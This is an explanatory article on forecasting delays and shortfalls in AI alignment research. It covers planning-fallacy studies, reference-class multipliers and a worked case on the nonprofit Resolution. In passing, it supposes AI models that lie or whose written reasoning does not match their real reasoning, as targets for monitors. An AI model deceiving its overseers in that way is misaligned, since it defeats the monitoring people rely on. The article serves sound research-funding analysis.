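# Judging alignment research agendas when research runs late and delivers less than promised

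## The planning fallacy and what a pessimistic test of an agenda asks

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist today, behave as the people who build and use them intend. It is part of technical AI safety, which Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, describes as work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". AI companies fund much of it through their own safety teams, and philanthropic foundations are the main source of money outside the companies. The largest foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Those figures are rough and cover much besides alignment research. Governments also contribute. The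 UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for independent researchers, to which OpenAI committed $7.5 million.

A funder usually has to judge an agenda, a programme of research with a stated goal and an argument for how reaching that goal would make AI safer. Arb Research lists dozens of agendas and gives most of them such an argument, known in the field as a "theory of change". One example is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The argument is that supervisors can read this text to see what the model is doing and catch misbehaviour before it causes harm. Arb Research adds that this depends on the written reasoning remaining an accurate account of the real reasoning. An agenda therefore involves two promises, that researchers can get the result in a certain time and that the result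 will do a certain amount of good, and either can fail without the other.

### The planning fallacy

Psychologists have studied predictions of how long projects will take for half a century. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that scientists and writers are "notoriously prone" to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have missed many schedules before. They named this the planning fallacy. The forecaster knows that similar projects ran late but still expects this one to finish on time.

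Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the kind of information forecasters use. A forecast based on the details of the case at hand, such as the steps of the plan, the people, and the known difficulties, takes what researchers now call the inside view. A forecast based on how similar projects turned out takes the outside view.

Inside-view forecasts tend to be too short because many things must all go right for a project to finish on time. A building opens on schedule only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of going to schedule, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Adding some slack seldom fixes the forecast, because people start from the original date and adjust too little. To take the outside view, a forecaster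 looks at how long similar projects usually take instead of listing possible mishaps.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect in 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis course at the University of Waterloo. An interviewer telephoned the students and asked for their best estimate of when they would submit, as well as the dates if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times as long. That average excludes four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

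| What the student assumed | Average prediction | Share who finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to assessing research proposals. Almost everyone should finish by their worst-case date, but here only about half did. A funder who asks applicants for their own pessimistic scenario, and checks that the agenda survives it, has probably tested something closer to the typical outcome.

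The predictions were still useful, because students who expected to take longer tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. This is a reason to lengthen a proposer's schedule rather than discard it. But these students are a poor guide to how much to lengthen it, since they were undergraduates a month or two from finishing a familiar kind of task. *Backward planning* reviews later evidence of the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. A multiplier for research lasting years, however, has to come from the records of research and engineering projects, including large ones, which commonly overrun.

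### Why the forecasts come out short

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the planning fallacy to people focusing on the plan and neglecting the past. Buehler and colleagues tested this explanation by having 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. Plans for the work made up 71% of the students' recorded thoughts, possible future problems 3%, and problems on earlier projects 1%. The link to error was weaker than the theory suggests, because students who finished on time had not mentioned the past significantly more often than those who finished late.

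A further experiment gave better support. Buehler and colleagues set 123 students a computer exercise and had some of them recall their past assignments before predicting when they would finish. Recall alone made almost no difference. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and then describe a plausible way that could happen. On average, these students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% met their prediction, against 29% of students without the prompt. But predictions in both groups were still typically off by nearly two days, because the corrected ones were too long about as often as too short. A funder who corrects for the planning fallacy can therefore expect a more accurate forecast for a portfolio of grants as a whole, but about the same error as before on any single grant.

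Outsiders are not always better judges. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when participants in the computer exercise would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the participants had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. Funders also judge other people's work from outside, and they too can be overly pessimistic.

Another explanation is wishful thinking. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate how much work a task will take because they enjoy expecting it to be easy, and that this enjoyment outweighs the later harm from poor planning. The model implies that paying people for accurate forecasts should shrink the bias and paying them to finish fast should enlarge it, and existing experiments broadly agree. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but they doubted that it fully explains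 the bias, because people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

A proposer may also know that a forecast is too optimistic. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) divides the causes of bad forecasts into honest mistakes, strategic misrepresentation and bad luck. Misrepresentation is common where promoters compete for someone else's money and know more about the project than the people who approve it. The paper's example is the Sydney Opera House, whose first budget was set low to win approval before an election.

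Research funding has the same structure, and researchers admit to the same behaviour. *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who had dealt with the main public research funder in Flanders. About 75% of applicants said that in the past decade they had at least sometimes overstated their confidence in a proposal's predictions, and 28% put themselves at the midpoint or higher on a scale from "never" to "almost always". Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for other funders, and people tend to under-report conduct labelled questionable.

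Promises about benefit warrant the same treatment. In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), Chubb and Watermeyer examined what 50 academics in the UK and Australia said about the parts of grant applications that forecast a project's value to society. A British professor quoted in The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* said of such claims, "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

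Luck alone does not explain the evidence, because it would produce early finishes as well as late ones, and in the thesis study virtually nobody finished well ahead of their best estimate. Deception does not explain the students' optimism, since they had no grant to win. Nor were they simply trying to look good. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues told half the participants that their predictions would be checked for accuracy, and those participants were just as optimistic as the rest. But a purely mental error should appear everywhere, and it does not. In *Planning for the planning fallacy* (2012), Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck examined about 4,000 public and private projects from two sources. In one set, practically every project went over budget. In the other, they found little or no bias in cost or time, which led them to question whether the planning fallacy is universal.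 Applicants for alignment grants both write detailed plans and compete for money, so probably more than one of these causes affects their estimates.

A funder needs to know the mix of causes because each has a different remedy. If applicants are absorbed in their plans, the funder can correct the forecast with the record of similar projects. If they are hopeful, it helps to reward accuracy and stop giving credit for speed, since a scoring sheet that favours early delivery will make the forecasts worse. If they deliberately understate their estimates, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend transparency, accountability and better-aligned incentives. A standard correction can backfire in this case, because, as Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues point out, contractors who expect officials to add 25% to every estimate can bid 20% low.

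A team can also gain by understating how long its work will take. Suppose two teams each need three years, and one says three while the other says two. A funder who multiplies every schedule by 1.5 will expect the honest team to take four and a half years and the other team to take three, so the correction penalizes the honest team for its accurate estimate.

### Delay, payoff and the deadline

Four quantities are enough to describe how an agenda can disappoint. Suppose a team asks for money to build a monitor that detects when an AI model is lying. The team promises a tool in two years that will catch eight lies in ten, but delivers one in three years that catches four in ten. The delay multiplier, k, is the actual time to the result divided by the promised time, here 1.5. The payoff fraction, f, is the benefit delivered divided by the benefit promised, here 0.5 if the benefit grows in proportion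 to the lies caught. The delivered benefit is calculated as though the tool had arrived in time, so that the delay counts only in k.

A tool doesn't protect anyone until somebody uses it. *Technical AI Safety Research*, a wiki article on the field, lists adoption by AI companies as a separate step from inventing a method and checking that it works. The adoption lag, a, is the time between the research result and its use by those who build or regulate AI. Suppose the lag is one year for the lie detector. The last quantity is the deadline, D, the date after which an agenda's results can no longer affect how the decisive AI systems are built. If D is three and a half years from now, the tool as promised would have been in use after three years, six months before the deadline. The tool as delivered comes into use after four years, too late to affect how those systems are built. Nobody knows D,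 so a funder has to work with a range of possible dates.

The pessimistic test is whether an agenda would still be better than the next best use of the money if it took k times as long as promised and delivered only a fraction f of the promised benefit. That alternative needs its own k and f, because its advocates are probably optimistic too. Even applying the same multiplier to every agenda can change their ranking. If everything takes twice as long as promised, a one-year project takes two years and a four-year project takes eight, so the longer project may miss the deadline while the shorter one still meets it.

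Alignment research may have no precedent, which would leave no record from which to estimate k. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some forecasts are essentially unique, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, recommends in *Planning Fallacy* asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about one's own, but he limits the advice to work that broadly resembles earlier work. Records from other fields can partly solve this problem. Kahneman and Tversky noticed in their report that projects in quite different technologies become easier to compare when forecasters estimate the percentage by which each will exceed its budget, because the overrun depends on how realistic planners are, and planners are much alike. The multiplier k is a ratio of that kind. The benefit of alignment work is harder to place in a class of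 past cases, so estimates of f are weaker.

A funder also cannot look at k alone, because a team that is falling behind can meet its deadline by dropping the hardest part of the work. Its record will then show k = 1 and a low f.

Delay matters more in alignment than in most of science because alignment research has a deadline. A medical treatment that arrives three years late fails the patients of those years but still helps everyone after them, whereas an alignment method that arrives after the decisive systems are in place may lose nearly all of its value. When the deadline is uncertain, each further year of delay raises the chance of missing it by the probability that it falls within that year. Some researchers think this risk already outweighs everything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, concluded in 2024 that alignment research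 was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" unless governments slowed AI development, according to the same wiki article.

In Buehler and colleagues' study of everyday tasks, about 81% of students with an outside deadline for their coursework handed it in on time, although only 39% had finished by the date they themselves predicted. People speed up when a due date approaches. Alignment researchers can't count on this, because nobody has set them a date and they may learn when the deadline was only after it has passed.

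## Restating an agenda as dated claims that can be checked

A funder can't calculate k without a promised date, or f without a promised benefit, and many proposals contain neither in a usable form. The first job is to rewrite the proposal as a short list of claims that somebody could later mark true or false. The list needs five entries:

1. **Final goal:** what would be different about AI systems, or about how people build them, if the agenda succeeded.
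2. **First useful result:** the earliest output that someone outside the team could use to make AI safer, even if the rest of the agenda failed.
3. **Dates:** when the team promises each of these.
4. **Conditions:** what else must be true for the result to matter.
5. **Adopter:** who has to act on the result, and what they would have to do.

The first useful result deserves the most care, because it comes soonest and gives the funder an early measurement of k. Each claim must be worded so that it can fail. For example, a team could fail to deliver a monitor that catches eight lies in ten by December 2028, on a test that someone else chose, but it could hardly fail to "improve lie detection". The funder should send the list to the team for correction before making the grant, since a team can easily disown a restatement it never accepted.

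### Resolution's claims about inputs and results

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026, at first under the name Sequent. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. In its launch announcement, Resolution said its final goal was to increase confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, that the system will be aligned. Developers can observe good behaviour in training and tests, but Resolution wants principled reasons to expect the same behaviour on long tasks in the real world, where a failure could do serious harm.

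Resolution sees two kinds of route to this goal. The first is a better science of deep learning, which could improve post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of data. The second is mathematical proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. Resolution aims for proofs that rest on simplifying assumptions, and hopes to move real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove the result for real neural networks.

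Sorting the public claims into inputs (money, staff, computing power) and results shows where the dates are.

| Claim | Type | Date given | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 full-time staff | Input | Two years after launch, so about mid-2028 | A headcount |
| $100–150 million in initial funding | Input | None | Already met by a $160 million grant, if the conditional part is paid |
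| Success with partly automated research | Result | None | Resolution has given no criterion |
| Improvements to post-training at leading AI companies | Result | "Near term" | A company confirms the change |
| A safety proof for a training method, under stated assumptions | Result | None | Other researchers check the proof |
| More confidence in alignment, or evidence of why it is hard | Result | None | Unclear |

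The only claim with a definite date concerns staff numbers. Resolution could reach 80 employees on schedule without producing a useful result, or make a breakthrough with a team of 20. Coefficient Giving, its sole funder so far, also tied part of its grant to inputs. It committed $108 million, plus $52 million that Resolution says depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Meeting these conditions would show only that Resolution is growing, though they make sense for a new organisation that has to hire before it can do much else.

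Two of Resolution's statements are compatible with almost any outcome. The grant's stated purpose is to make progress towards higher-confidence alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, and most honest research would do one or the other. Evidence of an obstacle can be valuable, but it needs its own entry on the list, with its own adopter. Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could be "loud" about obstacles. The audience for that evidence would be governments or companies that might slow down in response, and the claim to check is that at least one of them did.

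The other statement, a candid one, is that all of its research bets could fail. A funder can make this testable by asking for a probability for each bet. Resolution listed five areas of research. If one bet in each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 41%. But the bets depend on some of the same conditions, such as access to the most advanced models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that those conditions hold, that each bet has an independent 20% chance of success if they do, and that every bet fails if they don't. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 34%.

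The list should include the conditions that the result comes into use before the deadline, D, and that the assumptions behind any proof are close enough to real training for the proof to be informative. AI agents will do much of the research, so reviewers also have to catch the agents' mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect these to be harder to spot than human mistakes. Two of that paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution.

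The main adopters would be the companies that train frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Resolution argues that a larger organisation with heavy automation could do better than nonprofits working on alignment theory have so far, but it acknowledges that none of them has yet affected how deep learning works at that scale.

Resolution has not said what its first useful result will be, but it has published early work. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how one researcher directed AI agents to formalize the resolution of singularities, a theorem in geometry that singular learning theory relies on. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in AI usage. Resolution reported that it had already used the results to extend the theory. This is good evidence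 that Resolution can automate difficult mathematics quickly. On the list, it counts as an intermediate step, because the people using it for safety work are Resolution's own researchers.

### When a proposal gives no date

The easiest remedy is for the funder to ask researchers for their best estimates of when they will have a first useful result and when it will be adopted. The funder should also say that an early date earns no extra credit. Researchers who reply that nobody can schedule a discovery can usually still say when they would abandon the approach if it had produced nothing, and that date can also be checked.

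If the team won't name a date, the funder can estimate when the team will run out of money. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000, with most strong researchers joining at $236,000 or $346,000. Suppose that each employee costs $500,000 a year on average, including benefits and office space, and that the team grows steadily from 10 people to its target over two years, then stops. Suppose also that computing costs as much as staff. That is plausible for an organisation built around automation, because a single project spending $135,000 a week would cost about $7 million a year, as much as 14 employees.

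| Staff after two years | $108 million lasts | $160 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 60 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 80 | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |

The extra $52 million depends partly on hiring, so a small team would probably have the smaller sum and a large team the larger one. The money would last 3.5 years in the first case and 2.9 years in the second. If spending began in the second half of 2026, it would run out between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Halving the computing bill would add eight to eleven months.

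Resolution plans to raise larger sums once it has demonstrated success with partly automated research. To leave six months for fundraising before its money runs out, it needs convincing results by some point between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. The funder should label this date as inferred, because Resolution never promised it. It is a sensible time for a review but a poor basis for calculating k, because research teams often seek more money before their work is finished. The funder could also ask Resolution whether a result in 2029 would come too late, since the launch announcement described the next two to three years as a short timeline for affecting frontier systems.

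Some claims will remain untestable, and the funder should record that. "More confidence" is untestable until somebody specifies whose confidence and how to measure it. Claims about Resolution's philosophy programme are also untestable, because its initial agenda is advertised as "under development", with early hires expected to shape it. A funder may still want to pay for such work as a bet on the people. But an untestable claim should add nothing to the forecast benefit, and nobody should later count it as a promise kept.

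### Whether anyone will use the result

A funder can also forecast adoption. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* applied an AI forecasting tool, which the company sells, to 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors on 31 July 2026. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, an outside body would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's work. Only work produced after 1 August 2026 counted. FutureSearch chose this question because donors care more about impact than about whether a team produces its stated deliverable, and adoption is easier to observe than impact.

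The tool made three forecasts for each project, assuming that the donor gave nothing, part of the sum or all of it. Other donors could still step in if this one gave nothing, so the difference between the forecasts estimates what this donor's money would change. Forecasting only how funded projects will do would overstate the effect of the money, because donors tend to choose projects that already look likely to succeed.

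| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Amount sought | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Thane Ruthenis (world models) | A recognised safety group adopts new work | $200,000 | 21% | 34% |
| Abram Demski (Understanding Trust) | Two safety groups adopt the research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |
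| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, pilots or cites its proof-of-training work | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians sign its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |

Across all 18 projects, full funding raised the average chance of success from 33% to 47%, and half of the projects stayed below 50% even then. Success here means that the team produces something in time and somebody then adopts it. Money mostly helps with production. If a gift raises the chance of production from 60% to 90%, but only a third of finished results are adopted, the chance of adoption rises from 20% to 30%.

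The strict rules explain much of the low forecast for Transluce, which makes tools for examining how AI models behave. FutureSearch's published reasoning says that many AI companies and institutes already use these tools privately, and that the hard part is getting two of them to name the tools in an official evaluation. Anthropic did so when it released Claude 4, but FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* found no mention in any flagship model report from Anthropic or OpenAI since. A funder who wants safer models should count private use, though the evidence for it comes from Transluce itself. Even under looser rules, Transluce would face competition from the UK institute, which has built a similar tool and released it free.

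The cut-off date has a similar effect on the AI Futures Project. Its two best-known reports appeared before August 2026, so new citations of them don't count. This is useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for new work, but it makes the forecast a poor measure of the group's influence.

GPAI Policy Lab faces obstacles that would exist under any rules. It is developing cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained, which nobody has shown to work at scale. Even if they do, the extra computation may deter users. With enough funding, usable prototypes would probably arrive between late 2027 and mid-2028, leaving outside bodies only six to twelve months to act before the end of 2028. FutureSearch attributed most of the gain from funding to this timing. That cut-off is arbitrary, but a real deadline for alignment research would also leave little time for adoption.

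The individual percentages are uncertain. FutureSearch also gave the GPAI Policy Lab question to Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, which estimated the chance without a gift at 28%, compared with 11% from FutureSearch's own tool. The agent had found favourable evidence that the tool missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel on AI regulation. The tool lowered most of the 18 forecasts slightly for much the same reason, that institutions are slow to adopt outside work and reluctant to credit it formally, so the forecasts are not independent evidence about adoption.

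The Timaeus forecast is the closest thing to a forecast for Resolution. It gives a 49% chance that two outside safety groups will use or extend the methods, which is a fairly easy test. Resolution needs a company to change how it trains a frontier model, which is probably less likely by the same date. A full gift adds only three percentage points to the Timaeus forecast, largely because the Timaeus researchers have joined Resolution and already have large-scale funding.

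A funder can avoid confusing use with publicity by writing a separate claim for each and asking the adopter in confidence about any private use. For Resolution, the claim about use might be that by the end of 2029 at least one frontier AI company has changed its post-training because of a Resolution result, and that a named person at the company will confirm this to the funder. The date comes from the budget calculation, so Resolution should have the chance to replace it with its own.

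## Estimating the delay from past research and engineering projects

Once an agenda has a promised date for its first useful result, the funder can estimate how late that result will be. The standard method is reference class forecasting. The funder finds similar past projects, works out how far each overran, and assumes that the new project will overrun by about as much. This gives a spread of likely values for the delay multiplier, k.

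### Making the forecast

The funder should first choose a class of past projects, before looking at any overruns, or it may pick the class that gives the answer it wants. A narrow class contains projects that closely resemble the proposal, but usually too few of them. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues see this as a weakness of the method, since the typical overrun for single-span bridges won't help estimate the overrun for a double-span bridge.

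The next step is to divide the actual time by the promised time for each project. The promised time should be the one the team gave before it got the money, and the actual time should run until the team delivers what it originally promised, even if the project changed along the way. Teams often cite such changes to excuse a delay, and they are usually right that the project changed. A project with a large overrun is "almost always not exactly the same project as was originally costed", according to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* But Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, rejected this excuse for the weapons programmes they studied at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. They argued that the Air Force was choosing between levels of performance by certain dates, so the error that matters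 is the error in the promised performance and dates.

Suppose a funder is considering whether to fund the lie detector from the first section, which the team promises in 24 months. The funder has records of ten earlier grants for safety tools. The figures in this table are invented.

| Project | Promised (months) | Actual (months) | Ratio | New method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | No |
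| B | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | No |
| C | 20 | 26 | 1.3 | No |
| D | 10 | 14 | 1.4 | Yes |
| E | 24 | 36 | 1.5 | No |
| F | 10 | 17 | 1.7 | Yes |
| G | 12 | 24 | 2.0 | No |
| H | 10 | 23 | 2.3 | Yes |
| I | 12 | Still running after 36 | Over 3.0 | Yes |
| J | 24 | Abandoned after 30 | None | Yes |

The funder sets project J aside for now, because an abandoned project delivers nothing and can count as a zero in the payoff fraction, f. The funder keeps project I because its final ratio, though unknown, will certainly be the highest of the nine, so the funder can still rank it.

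The median is the fifth of the nine ratios, 1.5, which turns the promised 24 months into 36. For a cautious estimate, the funder uses the 80th percentile, the smallest ratio that at least 80% of the projects stayed within. That ratio is 2.3, which gives about 55 months. Leaving out project I because it had no end date would have lowered the cautious estimate to 48 months.

The last step is to adjust the estimate, but only for differences between the proposal and the class that the records link to delay. The lie detector depends on a new method, as did projects D, F, H and I, whose median is 2.0. Four projects are weak evidence, so the funder might move halfway, from 1.5 to 1.75, and expect the tool after 42 months.

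Few differences between a project and past ones justify adjusting the estimate. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) found the same main sources of error in every type of system it examined: how well defined the system was at the time of the estimate, later changes to it, and how much new technology it contained. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues add the management team's experience. An applicant's belief that the team is unusually good should not change the estimate unless the team's earlier projects finished closer to schedule than other people's.

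Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, plotted the ratio of actual to estimated cost for past projects at a chemical company. About 38% had stayed within budget, and 75% had cost no more than 2.4 times the estimate. A manager there with a new estimate of $10,000 could therefore have estimated a one-in-four chance of spending more than $24,000. Ratios of actual to estimated time can be used in the same way to estimate delays.

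### Industrial and military development

The evidence most applicable to alignment research comes from companies and governments developing new technology. *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects* (Thomas, 1971) described this evidence as limited, and it still is. Most of the studies that report time as well as cost date from about the same time.

*Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (Mansfield, 1996) summarises detailed records that Mansfield collected from two American drug firms, one making prescription drugs and the other selling over-the-counter medicines. At the prescription firm, more than 80% of projects exceeded the firm's initial estimates, and the average project took 1.61 times as long as planned. At the over-the-counter firm, the average was 2.95 times. Projects that attempted something new overran by more at both firms, averaging 1.89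 times the planned duration for new chemical entities at the prescription firm and 3.24 times for new products at the other.

Marshall and Meckling compared early estimates of when ten weapon systems would enter service with the actual dates. All ten were late, by two years on average. The ratio of actual to estimated time ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, with a mean and median of about 1.5. The delays and ratios imply that the original schedules were between two and six years long, about as long as many research grants.

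These ratios are probably too low, because Marshall and Meckling chose dates that made the errors as small as was reasonable. A shortage of money doesn't explain the delays, since none of the ten programmes had spent less than planned. But Marshall and Meckling measured the time until a weapon was operational, which includes some of the time needed to get it into use. A funder who applies these ratios and then adds a full adoption lag may count part of that time twice.

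Recent figures for engineering are lower. McKinsey's *R&D that's on time and on budget* reports an average overrun of about 25% across more than 1,100 software projects and about 30% across 1,600 chip designs. The chip designs were almost as likely to overrun by 80% as to finish on time. These averages are modest even though the article promotes a way of predicting delays, which gives McKinsey, a consultancy, a reason to exaggerate overruns. Sources can also differ widely on the same industry. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* reports that most surveys of software projects put the average cost overrun at 30–40%, whereas a well-known Standish Group report put it at 89%.

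| Type of project | Average ratio of actual to promised time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.25 | McKinsey |
| Chip design | About 1.3 | McKinsey |
| Weapon systems | 1.5 | Marshall and Meckling |
| Prescription drugs, all projects | 1.61 | Mansfield |
| Prescription drugs, new chemical entities | 1.89 | Mansfield |
| Over-the-counter medicines, all projects | 2.95 | Mansfield |
| Over-the-counter medicines, new products | 3.24 | Mansfield |

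Novelty accounts for some of this variation. Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to sort 22 weapon systems by the size of the advance each attempted. The small advances had cost about 1.3 or 1.4 times the early estimate and the large ones between 3.4 and 5 times, depending on how analysts adjusted for inflation and the number built. Time estimates were also worse for the more ambitious systems. Meadows and Marquis found a similar pattern at the chemical company. Projects that its scientists suggested cost 2.2 times the estimate on average, while projects that customers requested cost about 1.3 times the estimate, probably because customers tended to want modest changes to existing products.

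The average overrun was 195% of the planned time at one drug firm and 61% at the other. This difference, which novelty can't explain, may come from how each firm made its estimates. That is a good reason to look for an applicant's own record before using anyone else's.

Mansfield also found that the projects with the shortest time estimates had the largest proportional overruns. This is partly arithmetic, since underestimating a project's length makes its estimate shorter and its overrun larger. When two teams propose similar work, a funder should still usually apply the larger multiplier to the shorter estimate, which removes some of the advantage a team gains by understating its schedule.

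An underestimate can also slow the work itself. Meadows and Marquis describe a computer simulation of an engineering project that needed at least 36 months. When the managers' first estimate of the effort was wrong by 50%, the project took 58 months, or 1.6 times as long. The simulated project had two engineering groups, and when one fell too far behind, the other had to wait for its results. Real laboratories also lose time when they move staff onto a late project, because the newcomers have to learn the work.

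The drug and weapons records are more than half a century old. Mansfield acknowledged their age in 1996 and asked a few research executives whether forecasting had improved. They thought little had changed, and many believed forecasts had become worse because laboratories had cut the staff who made them.

### A replication project in cancer biology

Academic science rarely produces records of this kind because few scientists publish a schedule. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology is a useful exception because its organizers announced how much work they planned. In October 2013, the Center for Open Science promised independent checks of 50 important cancer studies, at about $26,000 a study, in *$1.3 million grant provided by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (2013). The researchers later chose 193 experiments from 53 papers.

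By 2020 they had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues, in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, traced where the rest were lost:

| Stage | Experiments | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for replication | 193 | 53 |
| Protocol passed peer review | 87 | 29 |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

Most of the losses came before any laboratory work began. None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough to repeat, so the team had to ask the original scientists for details. For about a third of the experiments, those scientists were unhelpful or didn't reply. Once work started, 67% of the approved protocols needed changes, and the laboratories could make only 41% of those changes.

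The completion date alone would not show most of this. Kwon reported in *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers* that the organisers began to cut the list of papers in 2015. If they had promised to finish in 2020, the project would have had k = 1 while completing 26% of the experiments. A funder using such projects as a reference class has to record both when each one ended and how much of the original work it delivered.

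The project is also informative because it required no discoveries. The researchers knew each experiment and its originally reported result in advance, but they still completed only a quarter of the experiments. Alignment research has some advantages over laboratory biology, since code and models are easier to copy than mice and cell lines. But an alignment team that needs a company's unreleased model, or its training details, depends on outsiders in much the same way.

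### Large projects and the Treasury's rule

The largest body of evidence on overruns concerns construction and other big projects. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that rail projects cost about 45% more than forecast on average and attracted about half the expected passengers. In a 2014 study of 245 large dams, Flyvbjerg, Atif Ansar and others found that the dams took 44% longer than planned and cost nearly twice as much. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, of which only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

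The average delay for dams (k = 1.44) is close to the figure for weapons, even though the two technologies have little in common. This supports Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion that proportional errors carry over between fields. But the drop from 8.5% to 0.5% shows that a project that finishes on time is not necessarily successful.

The British government has turned such evidence into a rule. In guidance on optimism bias first published in 2003, HM Treasury told officials to lengthen a proposed project's schedule by a standard percentage. The upper figure was 4% for standard buildings, 20% for standard civil engineering, 25% for non-standard civil engineering and 39% for non-standard buildings. For equipment and development projects, which include software and leading-edge technology, the upper figure was 54% for the schedule and 200% for cost.

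Officials start from the upper figure and reduce it only as they show that they have addressed the causes of past overruns. For equipment and development, they normally cannot go below 10%. An alignment funder could copy this arrangement, so that anyone who forecasts a shorter delay has to justify it. The upper figure, equivalent to k = 1.54, comes from a review of 50 large public projects, few of which resembled research, so it is better used as a minimum for alignment than as a central estimate.

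### How far the records apply to alignment

Calculating k requires an end point. A builder knows what a finished bridge looks like, but a team trying to understand deception in AI models may not know what would count as finished. The calculation should therefore use the first useful result as the end point, in the form the team agreed before the grant. Even the weapons data don't cover open-ended research. Marshall and Meckling studied only the work of turning tested ideas into working equipment, and they noted that the earlier stages were at least as uncertain.

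The military also penalized contractors more heavily for poor performance than for lateness, so when a design ran into trouble, the schedule usually slipped but the design still mostly met its performance requirements. Alignment teams seldom have a customer who insists on the original specification, so they can more easily publish a smaller result on time. The funder should therefore estimate k for the full result and use f to account for any shortfall.

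A further problem is that lists of finished projects leave out abandoned ones. Of 1,878 research projects that the US government funded at small firms, 624, or about a third, stopped before they were technically complete, according to *On the Failure of R&D Projects*. Abandoned projects were probably in more trouble than the rest. Meadows and Marquis found that unsuccessful projects exceeded their budgets by more than successful ones in all three laboratories with suitable data.

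The bias from leaving out unfinished projects is larger when outcomes vary more. If a third of projects never finish, the median for all projects started is roughly the 75th percentile for those that finish. For Marshall and Meckling's ten weapons, using that percentile would raise k only from 1.5 to about 1.6.

A funder can account for abandoned projects in two ways. It can treat them as infinitely late when estimating k and estimate f from finished projects only, or it can estimate k from projects that finish and count each abandoned one as a zero in f. The second is simpler and keeps the two quantities separate. Leaving abandoned projects out of both estimates would ignore abandonment, while counting them in both would penalise the agenda twice. Under either method, projects that are late but still running, such as project I in the invented table, belong in the estimate of k.

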